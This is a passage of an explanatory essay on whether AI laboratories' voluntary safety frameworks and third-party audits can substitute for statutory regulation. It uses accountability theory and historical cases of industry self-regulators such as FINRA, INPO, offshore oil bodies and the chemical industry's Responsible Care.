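# Whether AI laboratories' own safety regimes replace outside regulation

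## What it means for a private safety scheme to replace regulation

Some industries write and enforce their own safety rules, governments do this for others, and many arrangements combine the two. Since 2023, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have set up private safety schemes. Lawmakers, scholars and the companies disagree about whether these schemes replace law.

The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI laboratory is a company that develops such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards each requires.

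Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes, pays for and enforces itself. Statutory regulation means duties that the law sets and a public authority or court enforces. Several of the newer AI schemes fall between the two. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies plan a joint standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Other proposals call for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as an employee. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described "third-party accountability" as the point on which the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to agree. Their critics also want accountability, so the term needs a definition.

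### Accountability, step by step

The definition of accountability that best fits this dispute comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that accountability had become one of those concepts "that no one can be against", and he proposed a narrow test instead. An actor must have an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the test can also apply to a company.

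Each step excludes something that people often call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because publication does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. A safety framework on a laboratory's website therefore provides transparency, which a forum needs, but it does not create a forum. A forum that can ask questions and pass judgment is also not enough if its judgment can have no consequences. Scholars disagree about this last point, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens sided with those who require the possibility of sanctions, though he counted informal ones such as ruinous publicity and did not require that anyone impose them.

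A safety scheme that an AI company volunteers for can still pass Bovens's test, because the obligation to explain can be self-imposed, as in his example of voluntary audits. The scheme fails if the company remains free to give whatever account it likes. The consequences also need not come from the forum that asks the questions. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything but reports to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Bovens called this "diagonal" accountability. In vertical accountability, the forum itself holds formal power over the actor, while in horizontal accountability nobody does and the actor explains itself voluntarily. An outside auditor with no powers can therefore be part of a real accountability relation, provided its findings reach someone who has powers and is willing to use them.

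### From a company pledge to a public regulator

Schemes range from private to public. At the private end, a single company announces rules for itself. Further along, several companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members. This body may stand alone or have a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can overrule the private scheme or act when it fails. At the public end, a public authority enforces the rules itself.

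Terms for private regulatory schemes vary from author to author. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement by the British communications regulator, reserves "self-regulation" for schemes without formal oversight and uses "co-regulation" for those where an authority keeps backstop powers. Priest, in *The Privatization of Regulation* (1997–98), distinguished five models by degree of government involvement and called one supervised self-regulation. She also observed that even a voluntary code often operates in the "shadow" of government, since the prospect of a law prompts companies to act. A more recent OECD working paper, *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, finds that governments increasingly blend the models by setting the objectives and leaving the means, and much of the delivery, to private actors under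 public oversight.

Where a scheme sits on the range affects how it copes when safety costs money. Ofcom argued in evidence to the Leveson inquiry into the British press, reprinted in the Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), that self-regulation relies on a strong match between the industry's incentives and the public interest, and is unlikely to work when the two diverge. Co-regulation also struggles then, but usually less, because the backstop body may sanction participants who fail to find a solution. Ofcom thought statutory regulation was usually the most effective where incentives and the public interest clearly diverge. As a statutory regulator, Ofcom could be expected to favour statutory regulation, but it also praised several industry schemes, including a British one that restricts young people's access to adult content on mobile phones.

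*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running, uses a stricter definition of self-regulation for AI. The participating companies set the standards, and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. The study rates this the weakest of its four scenarios, in part because three of the mechanisms require a trusted outside verifier, which the scenario by definition lacks. The study leaves open the possibility that an industry could create such a verifier, so the low rating applies to companies that check themselves, not to a scheme with independent auditors.

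### Five questions for comparing schemes

Priest listed seven functions that a complete regulatory system needs: making rules, communicating them, monitoring, enforcement, adjudication, sanctions, and evaluation of the system itself. Private bodies can perform any of them, she noted, except that criminal penalties remain with the state. The list leaves out money and control over information, and a scheme could have all seven functions in place while its inspector lived in fear of losing the contract. Five questions cover the ground more directly:

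1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who pays?
3. Who picks and dismisses the inspector?
4. Who decides what to publish?
5. Who can punish?

The table gives typical answers along the range. Real schemes often borrow answers from more than one column.

| | Company pledge | Industry body | Supervised industry body | Statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company | Member firms together | Member firms, with a public authority's approval | Legislature or public authority |
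| Payment | The company | Members' fees | Members' fees | Taxes, or a levy under law |
| Inspector | The company | The body | The body, subject to the authority's objection | The authority |
| Publication | The company | The body | The body, within the authority's rules | The authority, within the law |
| Punishment | Customers, and courts under general law | The body, up to expulsion | The body, with the authority behind it | The authority and the courts |

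### A boiler maker and its inspector

Suppose that a company makes steam boilers in a country with no boiler law. It hires an engineer to inspect them. The company wrote the pressure limits, pays her, and can replace her next year. Her report goes only to the directors, and only they can act if she finds a cracked seam. People injured by an explosion can sue, because general liability law applies whether or not an industry regulates itself, but only afterward. Even if the inspection is competent, it does not make the company accountable to the public by Bovens's test, because nobody outside the company can question it about the seam or penalize it before an explosion.

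If an engineers' association writes the pressure limits and the other four answers stay the same, the company can no longer pass a weak boiler by lowering the limit. The public gains a fixed standard, although it never sees the measurements. The change may also hurt the public, because the association could know less than the company about a new design and take years to revise its limits.

If instead the town pays the engineer out of taxes, her wages no longer come from the firm she inspects. But the company still chooses her, so a strict engineer still loses the work, and the townspeople now bear a cost that used to fall on the boiler trade. They would probably benefit more if the company kept paying her but a public office assigned her and only that office could dismiss her. A harsh report would then no longer put her next contract at risk, though she would probably know the factory less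 well and find its staff less open with her.

Suppose next that the engineer may publish her whole report without asking. She still has no power to punish, and the company can still drop her afterwards. But insurers can now raise their premiums, buyers can go elsewhere, legislators can summon the directors, and after an accident a court can see what the directors knew. As in Bovens's case of the ombudsman, people other than the inspector impose the consequences. The company will object that the report gives away its designs, and it may start showing her less. One compromise is a redaction right, which lets the company remove certain information from the report before publication. The public loses less information if the contract narrowly defines what the company may remove.

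The last change gives a public authority the power to halt sales of dangerous boilers. Directors who know that a hidden defect could close the factory then have a new reason to repair it. But if the other four answers stay the same, the authority learns of a cracked seam only if the company reports it, and the company's own engineer judges the seam by the company's own limits. The value of each answer depends on the others, so the power to punish and the power to publish are each worth more to the public when both exist.

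### Substitute, complement and pre-emption

A private safety scheme can substitute for law, complement it or pre-empt it. A boiler makers' association substitutes for law if it keeps explosions as rare as a good statute would and makes its members answer for the ones that happen. It complements law if it makes the law work better, for instance by supplying test methods and training engineers where a statute requires competent inspection. It pre-empts law if Parliament drops a boiler bill because the association has announced a scheme, and the scheme then checks very little.

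Priest thought self-regulation was most likely to work where there are few firms, leaving the industry is expensive, the firms have a record of cooperating, the expertise is within the industry, someone can punish non-compliance, and customers value compliance. She also listed fair ways of settling disputes and some role for the public among the favorable conditions. Ofcom emphasized incentives and warned against relying on self-regulation where a company gains by staying out of the scheme or by joining and ignoring its code.

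The founders' motives do not settle how a private scheme relates to regulation. Cafaggi and Renda, in *Public and Private Regulation* (2012), found that some private schemes arose to solve problems governments could not handle, others arose to keep public regulators out of a field, and some concealed a cartel. But a scheme created only to avoid a law may still work, and a legislature may mistake a weak scheme with sincere founders for a solution. The absence of a law does not settle the matter either. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how corporate practices affect public support for legislation, records the worry that voluntary programmes crowd out legal accountability. It also accepts that crowding out can be beneficial under certain conditions, because self-regulation can cost less to run. That benefit depends on companies making a genuine effort, and may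 be smaller than what public regulation would bring.

Pre-emption has two senses, and the AI debate uses both. In political pre-emption, a private scheme makes binding law less likely, later or weaker. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can adopt modest restraints to forestall stricter public rules. In an account for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra said these restraints signal to citizens, activists and politicians that the industry is dealing with the problem and that a burdensome law is unnecessary. A private scheme may also delay a law without preventing it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of firms, regulators and activists, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

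Legal pre-emption occurs when a higher level of law displaces a lower one, as when a US federal statute displaces state statutes. An industry association cannot displace laws itself, but it can offer its private scheme to the national legislature as a reason to displace state laws. A bill that did so for that reason would combine both kinds of pre-emption.

Legal pre-emption is written into the statute. Political pre-emption is much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with a law that never passed, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the private scheme.

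### The two claims about AI

Critics argue that a private AI safety scheme gives legislators a reason to wait, while the laboratories keep control of the standard, the inspector and the consequences. If the scheme then fails, they say, the harm has already happened and there is no law to deal with it. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, makes a similar argument in *Slippery slop*, using Meta as her example. Meta's self-governance initiatives from about 2018 seemed to her intended to forestall government scrutiny, and later jury trials, she writes, revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children. Khan wants prosecutors to use the liability and consumer protection laws that already apply to AI companies, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

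The defenders reply that outsiders who can see inside a laboratory, verify its claims and publish what they find make it more answerable today, whereas a statute may be years away and may be written by people who know little about the technology. Such checking, by an organisation that is neither the company nor the government, is called third-party verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a demanding version in which auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information and keep checking throughout a system's development and use. It reports that most outside assessments now rely on public information, and that where they do not, the developer can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the control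 of the White House. A public authority can indeed depend on a president, as an inspector can depend on a client.

The two camps are closer on design than their rhetoric suggests. Khan asks for truly independent supervision, and *Frontier AI Auditing* presents auditing as a complement to regulation, not a replacement. They disagree about whether a legislature that sees auditors at work will feel more or less need to act, and about who can punish laboratories in the meantime. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that once laboratories make their safety commitments public, the FTC could act against any that break them, and an auditor's record would help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident. This would be a limited government backstop, because the FTC could enforce only what each laboratory had chosen to promise. The Cato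 Institute also counts it as an advantage that each laboratory may choose its own auditor without a government licence, which is the boiler maker's answer to the third question.

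## Industry self-regulators under government supervision, from stockbrokers in 1938 to offshore oil after 2010

American stockbrokers have policed one another under federal supervision since 1939, and the companies that run American nuclear power plants have inspected one another since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Congress put the brokers' body under a federal agency with power over its rules and punishments. No agency oversees the nuclear industry's body, although a separate government regulator can shut down any member's reactor. Offshore oil companies adopted part of the nuclear model after receiving official advice in 2011 to copy it.

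### How the stockbrokers' regulator works

The Maloney Act of 1938 let securities dealers in the over-the-counter market, where shares trade directly rather than on an exchange, form an association to write and enforce rules for its members. The association would operate under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), a filing to the Supreme Court, presents FINRA as a private corporation that carries on a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation.

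Member firms fund FINRA through fees. Its staff examine firms and bring charges, and its hearing panels can fine a firm, suspend a broker or expel either from the trade. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to belong, so an expelled firm has to close. In *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*, Perera (2026) reported that FINRA had expelled a New York firm and its co-founders, and fined its chief compliance officer, over claims that the founders had traded excessively in customers' accounts to earn revenue.

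FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC for approval. Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can bring its own case against a broker, and it can censure or restrict FINRA for failing to enforce the rules. Before 1975, as the SEC (1996) explained in a report on the NASD, it could generally only cancel a self-regulator's registration or write rules itself, and it rarely acted. Closing the body that policed thousands of brokers would have been a drastic response to slack enforcement.

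The same report makes the usual case for delegation, which is that brokers understand their trade and can respond quickly to problems, and that their association saves the government the cost of a larger staff and can demand ethical standards above the legal minimum. But these benefits depend on the association's willingness to look for wrongdoing among its own members, which the NASD lacked in the early 1990s.

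### The NASD and the price of Nasdaq shares

The NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers called market makers quoted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap, or spread, was part of the market makers' income and a cost to investors. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares the market makers quoted only even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½, so the spread could not fall below a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately resold them would lose at least $250, a loss that quotes in odd eighths could have halved. Other market makers sometimes harassed those who narrowed their spreads or refused to trade with them.

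According to the SEC, the NASD had evidence of this convention by 1990. In June of that year its Trading Committee, dominated by market makers, discussed what one member called an "ethic" against narrow spreads and decided to leave the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive described the practice in a memorandum to management and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but the NASD still opened no investigation. When two economists published a study in 1994 that suggested tacit collusion, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the economists. The SEC also found that the NASD had an agreement with an outside economist that allowed it to prevent publication of the results by paying $1,000.

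Market makers had great influence over punishment too. NASD staff who wanted to bring a disciplinary case needed permission from a committee of members, and the same committee then judged the case. NASD managers also asked member firms to evaluate individual examiners. The NASD put substantial resources into pursuing firms that traded heavily through its automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked, but it was lax towards market makers who reported trades late or refused to honour their own quotes. At least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades between February and December 1994 were reported late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange.

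The SEC did correct the NASD, but only after the economists' study, a series of lawsuits and press reports had raised the alarm. It opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of subpoenaed recordings of traders' telephone calls and analysed more than a year of trading data. In August 1996, the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. It put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and agreed that members' committees would no longer decide whether to prosecute. An outside consultant approved by the SEC would check compliance for three years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*.

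This is good evidence that a supervisor can repair a self-regulator, because the SEC obtained records the NASD had never sought and forced changes in who controlled it. But the repair came six years after the Trading Committee's discussion, and the SEC acknowledged that it had also been responsible for overseeing the market. In 2005 it had to issue another critical report on the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq. The rule about outsiders on the board survives at FINRA, where public governors must outnumber industry ones, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article on a proposed AI body modelled on FINRA. The article also warns of "composition drift", in which public governors could acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

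### How much supervision the Constitution requires

FINRA's critics in court complain of too much enforcement. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm facing expulsion, argued that FINRA's position was unconstitutional whether it was private or part of the government. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Alpine argued, a private body may not exercise government power without close government supervision, and if FINRA is instead part of the government, it violates the Constitution's rules on appointing and removing officials.

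The federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a partial victory in November 2024. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that the court barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion of Alpine before the SEC had reviewed it, but the majority refused to go further. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court required review first because expulsion, unlike other sanctions, forces a firm to close its securities business, and a later SEC decision cannot reverse the damage. The court did not decide whether FINRA's leaders hold office lawfully.

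Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take up the wider question. The Justice Department opposed the request, arguing that Alpine had already won relief on its nondelegation argument and that the case was a poor one for deciding the rest, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The Court refused on 2 June 2025, as shown in its docket for *No. 24-904* (2025). FINRA then proposed to delay expulsions and similarly severe sanctions until the SEC had completed its review or the firm had waived it, as FindKnowDo reports in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*. So the main result of Alpine's challenge has been stronger government oversight of FINRA's sanctions.

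Litigation over FINRA's powers continues. In June 2026 another appeals court ruled against a firm owner who claimed to be outside FINRA's reach because he had never registered, but it raised doubts about punishing people without a jury (InvestmentNews, 2026, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*). In July the same court declined to rehear a challenge to FINRA's in-house hearings (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). A broker has since asked the Supreme Court to rule on FINRA's power to impose fines in-house, and claims that taking the constitutional argument to the SEC first would have been "futile" (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

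The strongest complaint about the SEC's role comes from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a litigation group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies. Its *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) says that the SEC provides virtually no supervision while FINRA investigates and prosecutes. It describes a North Carolina broker whose case took ten years, including four years waiting for the SEC to decide his first appeal. This is one side's account, but a review that arrives years later does little for a firm that FINRA has wrongly punished. It does even less about undue leniency, the NASD's failing in the 1990s, because a firm that escapes punishment has no reason to appeal.

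### The nuclear industry inspects itself

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The utilities fund the non-profit, which aims for "excellence" in running plants, a higher standard than the legal minimum. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon inquiry, INPO inspected 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

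An INPO inspection team combines the institute's own staff with experienced people from other utilities. The team watches operators and maintenance crews and compares what it sees with written performance objectives, such as that supervisors should monitor daily work and correct poor practice. It presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting and gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 down to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO's president has gone through them, company by company, with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting.

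Nuclear chief executives care about each other's ratings because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this predicament. It describes an extraordinary transformation in the standards and management of nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. Rees calls the method behind it communitarian regulation. The industry developed a shared morality about how a responsible operator behaves, and its members enforced it on each other. He judges self-regulation favourably and presents its success as surprising.

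The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, is outside this circle. It writes binding rules, inspects plants itself and can order a plant to stop operating. The other outside party with leverage over the utilities is an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. By Bovens's test, a chief executive who must explain a poor rating to peers, an insurer and possibly the NRC is accountable to several forums, although people living near the plant have no direct part in any of them.

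### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company operated and partly owned, gives an unusually close view of INPO at work. In January 1988 Austin, a company executive, sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board (Austin 1988).

Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when INPO inspectors found declining performance and told the chief executive. They returned in December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He also sent a special letter about management's defensiveness, met the two top executives privately in April 1986, and had a small team check progress. The NRC reached similar conclusions, and its chairman also met the chief executive in November 1986. By then INPO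 had inspected the plant again, noted some improvement, and raised the rating to 4.

Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because of reports that operators slept on duty. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. They went to the NRC after telling the company's managers without success. In later interviews, staff described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews, but gave way in December 1987 after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

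INPO put more pressure on the company's leaders after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not changed its approach. INPO gave the plant a 5 again that autumn. In the January letter Pate complained that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to the plant's co-owners, the NRC's leaders and the insurer, which required access to INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he also said that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to run its nuclear business. The chairman and the president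 both left their posts in 1988, and the NRC allowed a restart in 1989.

INPO had identified the weakness in management more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company correct it. The plant kept running despite INPO's ratings until the NRC ordered it shut. INPO then gave the company's directors, who could replace its senior executives, a blunt judgement of those executives by people from their own industry. A government inspector would have found that harder to provide.

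Pate also gave too little weight to outsiders in his letter. He thought the company was adding too many independent monitors, who would weaken its managers' authority, and he noted that the operators resented the General Electric engineers. But these outsiders exposed the sleeping, and the managers to whom Pate wanted to return authority had heard the engineers' complaints first.

### Davis-Besse and the limits of the backstop

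In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had developed over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in their inspections. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but accepted a delay until February. The owner had given the agency misleading information about the condition of the lid and later paid a large penalty.

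By 2002 INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years, and the utilities had good reason to fear another accident. Even so, the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was not adequately inspected. Peers can only put pressure on an owner over problems they know about, so an owner who misreads or conceals a defect can keep its good standing until the defect becomes visible. Government oversight had the same weakness at Davis-Besse, because the NRC relied on bad information when it decided on the inspection delay.

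Campaign groups have long argued, on other grounds, that the NRC is too soft. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. It also cites an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused most of his colleagues of hostility to their own regulatory mission. The Union of Concerned Scientists' more balanced *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several troubled plants, but argues that the NRC's own managers dismiss signs that their staff are afraid to raise problems. If these critics are right, INPO's members had less to fear from the government than the Peach Bottom shutdown suggests.

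### Offshore oil copies part of the model

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people and caused an enormous oil spill. In its January 2011 report, the national commission on the disaster proposed that the oil industry create a self-policing body like the nuclear industry's INPO. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, treats as key the idea that this body would supplement government regulation.

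The commission knew of an earlier case in which the industry's work had taken the place of a rule. In late 1991 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil companies' trade association, asked the federal offshore regulator to postpone action so that the API could write a safety standard itself, and the regulator agreed. According to *API is compromised says deepwater report*, an article by the campaign group Oil Change International that quotes the commission at length, the resulting 1993 document left out a key element of safety management and did not cover drilling rigs. A mandatory federal rule on safety management came only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. This is close to political pre-emption, though the regulator's consent makes it hard to blame the API alone for the delay.

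*Blame to go around*, in Safety+Health, reports that the commission considered the API a reliable writer of technical standards but thought its lobbying compromised it as a guardian of safety. The API replied that a single accident should not cast doubt on a whole industry and that it was already developing a safety programme for deepwater work. According to Petroleum News, the commission said that in recent years the fatality rate on rigs in American waters had been four times that in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in working conditions or record-keeping could explain some of the gap, but a comparison of the same companies under different regulators is harder to dismiss than one accident.

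The API and other industry groups then formed the Center for Offshore Safety, which develops guidance, collects safety data from its members and accredits the firms that audit their safety management systems. In 2016, five years after the commission advised separating safety from lobbying, the National Academies still saw a need for an independent body devoted to offshore safety and environmental protection, with no advocacy role. They named the Center as a possible candidate, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016).

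Offshore drilling also lacked several other features of the nuclear industry. INPO dealt with a small group of utilities that ran similar equipment and, in its early years, mostly did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other their problems. Offshore drilling involves many operators and contractors who compete for leases and contracts and guard their technology. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, while an oil company could drill without joining the Center. The Center had no confidential ranking like the one INPO's president showed all the chief executives, and no insurer required the Center's reports. For much of the period before 2010, the federal offshore regulator had also given companies little reason to expect it to act if they did not.

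### Why a self-regulator enforces harder when government may step in

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents an economic model of a self-regulator whose task is to stop its members from cheating customers. The self-regulator chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, with the aim of benefiting its members. The members then compete for customers by offering contracts. In the model, members prefer investigations to be rarer than their customers would choose, even though honesty might win them more business.

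A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an investment pays either $100 or nothing, and only the broker can see which. The broker promises the customer a share $R$ of a good result. If he reports honestly, he keeps $100 - R$. If he falsely reports a bad result, he keeps the full $100 unless an investigator catches him, which happens with probability $p$ and costs him everything. He will be honest only if

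$$100 - R \geq (1-p) \times 100, \quad \text{or} \quad R \leq 100p.$$

When investigators check 90% of reported failures, a broker can credibly promise the customer up to $90 out of $100, and competition pushes him towards that figure, leaving him $10. When they check only 60%, customers will not believe a promise above $60, because a broker who made one would gain more by cheating. Even fierce competition then leaves him $40. Lax enforcement therefore works like an agreement to keep prices high, although no broker cheats or agrees on a price. The members can cut investigations only so far before customers stop investing.

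Suppose a government can also investigate, but at greater cost. It would find intervention worthwhile only if the self-regulator checked fewer than 80% of cases, and would then raise the rate to 90%. The members would therefore choose 80% themselves, because this leaves them $20 rather than the $10 they would keep after an intervention. DeMarzo and colleagues show more generally that the threat of government enforcement makes the self-regulator enforce more, by just enough to keep the government out.

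The government in this example never investigates anyone, yet the threat that it might halves the brokers' margin. So when a supervisor is inactive, the self-regulator may be working hard because the threat is credible, or the supervisor may have no intention of acting. The model also implies that customers still get less enforcement than they would choose, because the members do only enough to keep the government from investigating.

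*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. The results matched the theory's predictions, including that oversight can largely offset the members' market power even when the government investigates less efficiently. Because the experimenters controlled the conditions, the results are causal evidence that people facing these incentives respond as the theory predicts, but they cannot establish that the SEC or the NRC ever posed such a threat.

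The NASD's records allow a rough test of the model in a real market. The SEC counted formal disciplinary cases against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. There were two cases for refusing to honour a quoted price in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993, two in 1994 and thirteen in 1995. Cases for misreporting trades fell from nine in 1991 to three in 1994, then rose to sixteen in 1995. The SEC observed that the NASD had made both violations priorities after learning of the SEC's concerns. The timing fits the model, although the NASD was also under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity in the same months.

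The same three economists found a disadvantage of self-regulation that the threat of government action may not remove. Customers can discipline a broker without an investigation, by leaving after poor results. This costs less than investigating, but it also punishes honest brokers who were unlucky. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that a self-regulator's investigations can crowd out such penalties in a way that benefits its members and harms their customers. Self-regulation can thus displace market pressure as well as pressure for a law.

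### Conditions for a working self-regulator, and the evidence on INPO

The five questions from the boiler example bring out how the three bodies differ.

| | FINRA | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FINRA, with SEC approval | INPO and its member utilities | API and the Center, alongside federal rules |
| Payment | Member firms | Member utilities | Member companies |
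| Inspector | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and peers from other utilities | Accredited audit firms |
| Publication | FINRA publishes disciplinary results | Ratings go to chief executives, and reports to the insurer | Mostly pooled data |
| Punishment | Fines and expulsion, with SEC review | Peer pressure, with the insurer and the NRC outside | Little beyond loss of membership, with the federal regulator outside |

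Industry money pays for all three, so the source of funding cannot explain why some worked better than others. How easily members can leave explains more. A broker needs FINRA membership to trade, and a nuclear utility that left INPO would have had to explain itself to its insurer and the NRC. It also matters whether the body has another role. The NASD treated wide spreads as a threat to Nasdaq's competitive position instead of a possible breach of the rules, and the API lobbied for the oil industry while writing its safety standards.

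The public authority must also be able to find things out for itself. The SEC made little progress against the Nasdaq convention until it had the traders' tapes, and the NRC learned about the sleeping operators because the engineers could go to it directly. Responsible Care, the chemical companies' self-regulation programme, had no such authority above it, so its record belongs with those of the voluntary schemes.

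The evidence on INPO itself is mostly historical. Rees documents how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities had their own reasons to avoid another. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Peach Bottom case supports a narrower causal claim. The letters show that INPO's findings reached the directors, the co-owners and the insurer, so INPO clearly gave them information and arguments for changing the management. The letters do not show whether the directors would have acted without the NRC's shutdown order, which was already nine months old when Pate wrote.

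## Voluntary schemes that hold off law, from the chemical industry in the 1980s to experiments in 2019

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

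A company that spent heavily on safety could therefore still lose its good reputation because of an accident at a competitor's plant. The utilities that founded INPO had been in the same position after Three Mile Island. The chemical companies also turned to self-regulation, but without inspectors. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme their Canadian counterparts had begun a few years earlier.

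### What the members promised

Every CMA member had to adopt Responsible Care or leave the association. The programme consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning with the surrounding community, the transport of chemicals, and what customers did with them.

The codes specified what companies had to have in place, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing" reductions in waste and releases, but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

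Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The CMA's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox were writing, it had never expelled one, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may agree to punish each other. The association relied instead on what one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", holding meetings at which well-run companies could help or embarrass the others.

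The programme spread to many countries, but its rigour varied. *Voluntary Codes*, a collection on private governance, notes that many national chemical associations did not require their members to take part, and that the American and Australian versions were arguably stronger than the Canadian one in some respects. The American results below therefore come from one of the more demanding versions.

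### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. Economists who think self-regulation needs penalties expect companies with poor records to join a scheme for the reputation and make less effort once they have it. Other scholars expect members to improve even without penalties, because their peers shame them, their managers come to accept higher standards, and companies learn useful methods from each other.

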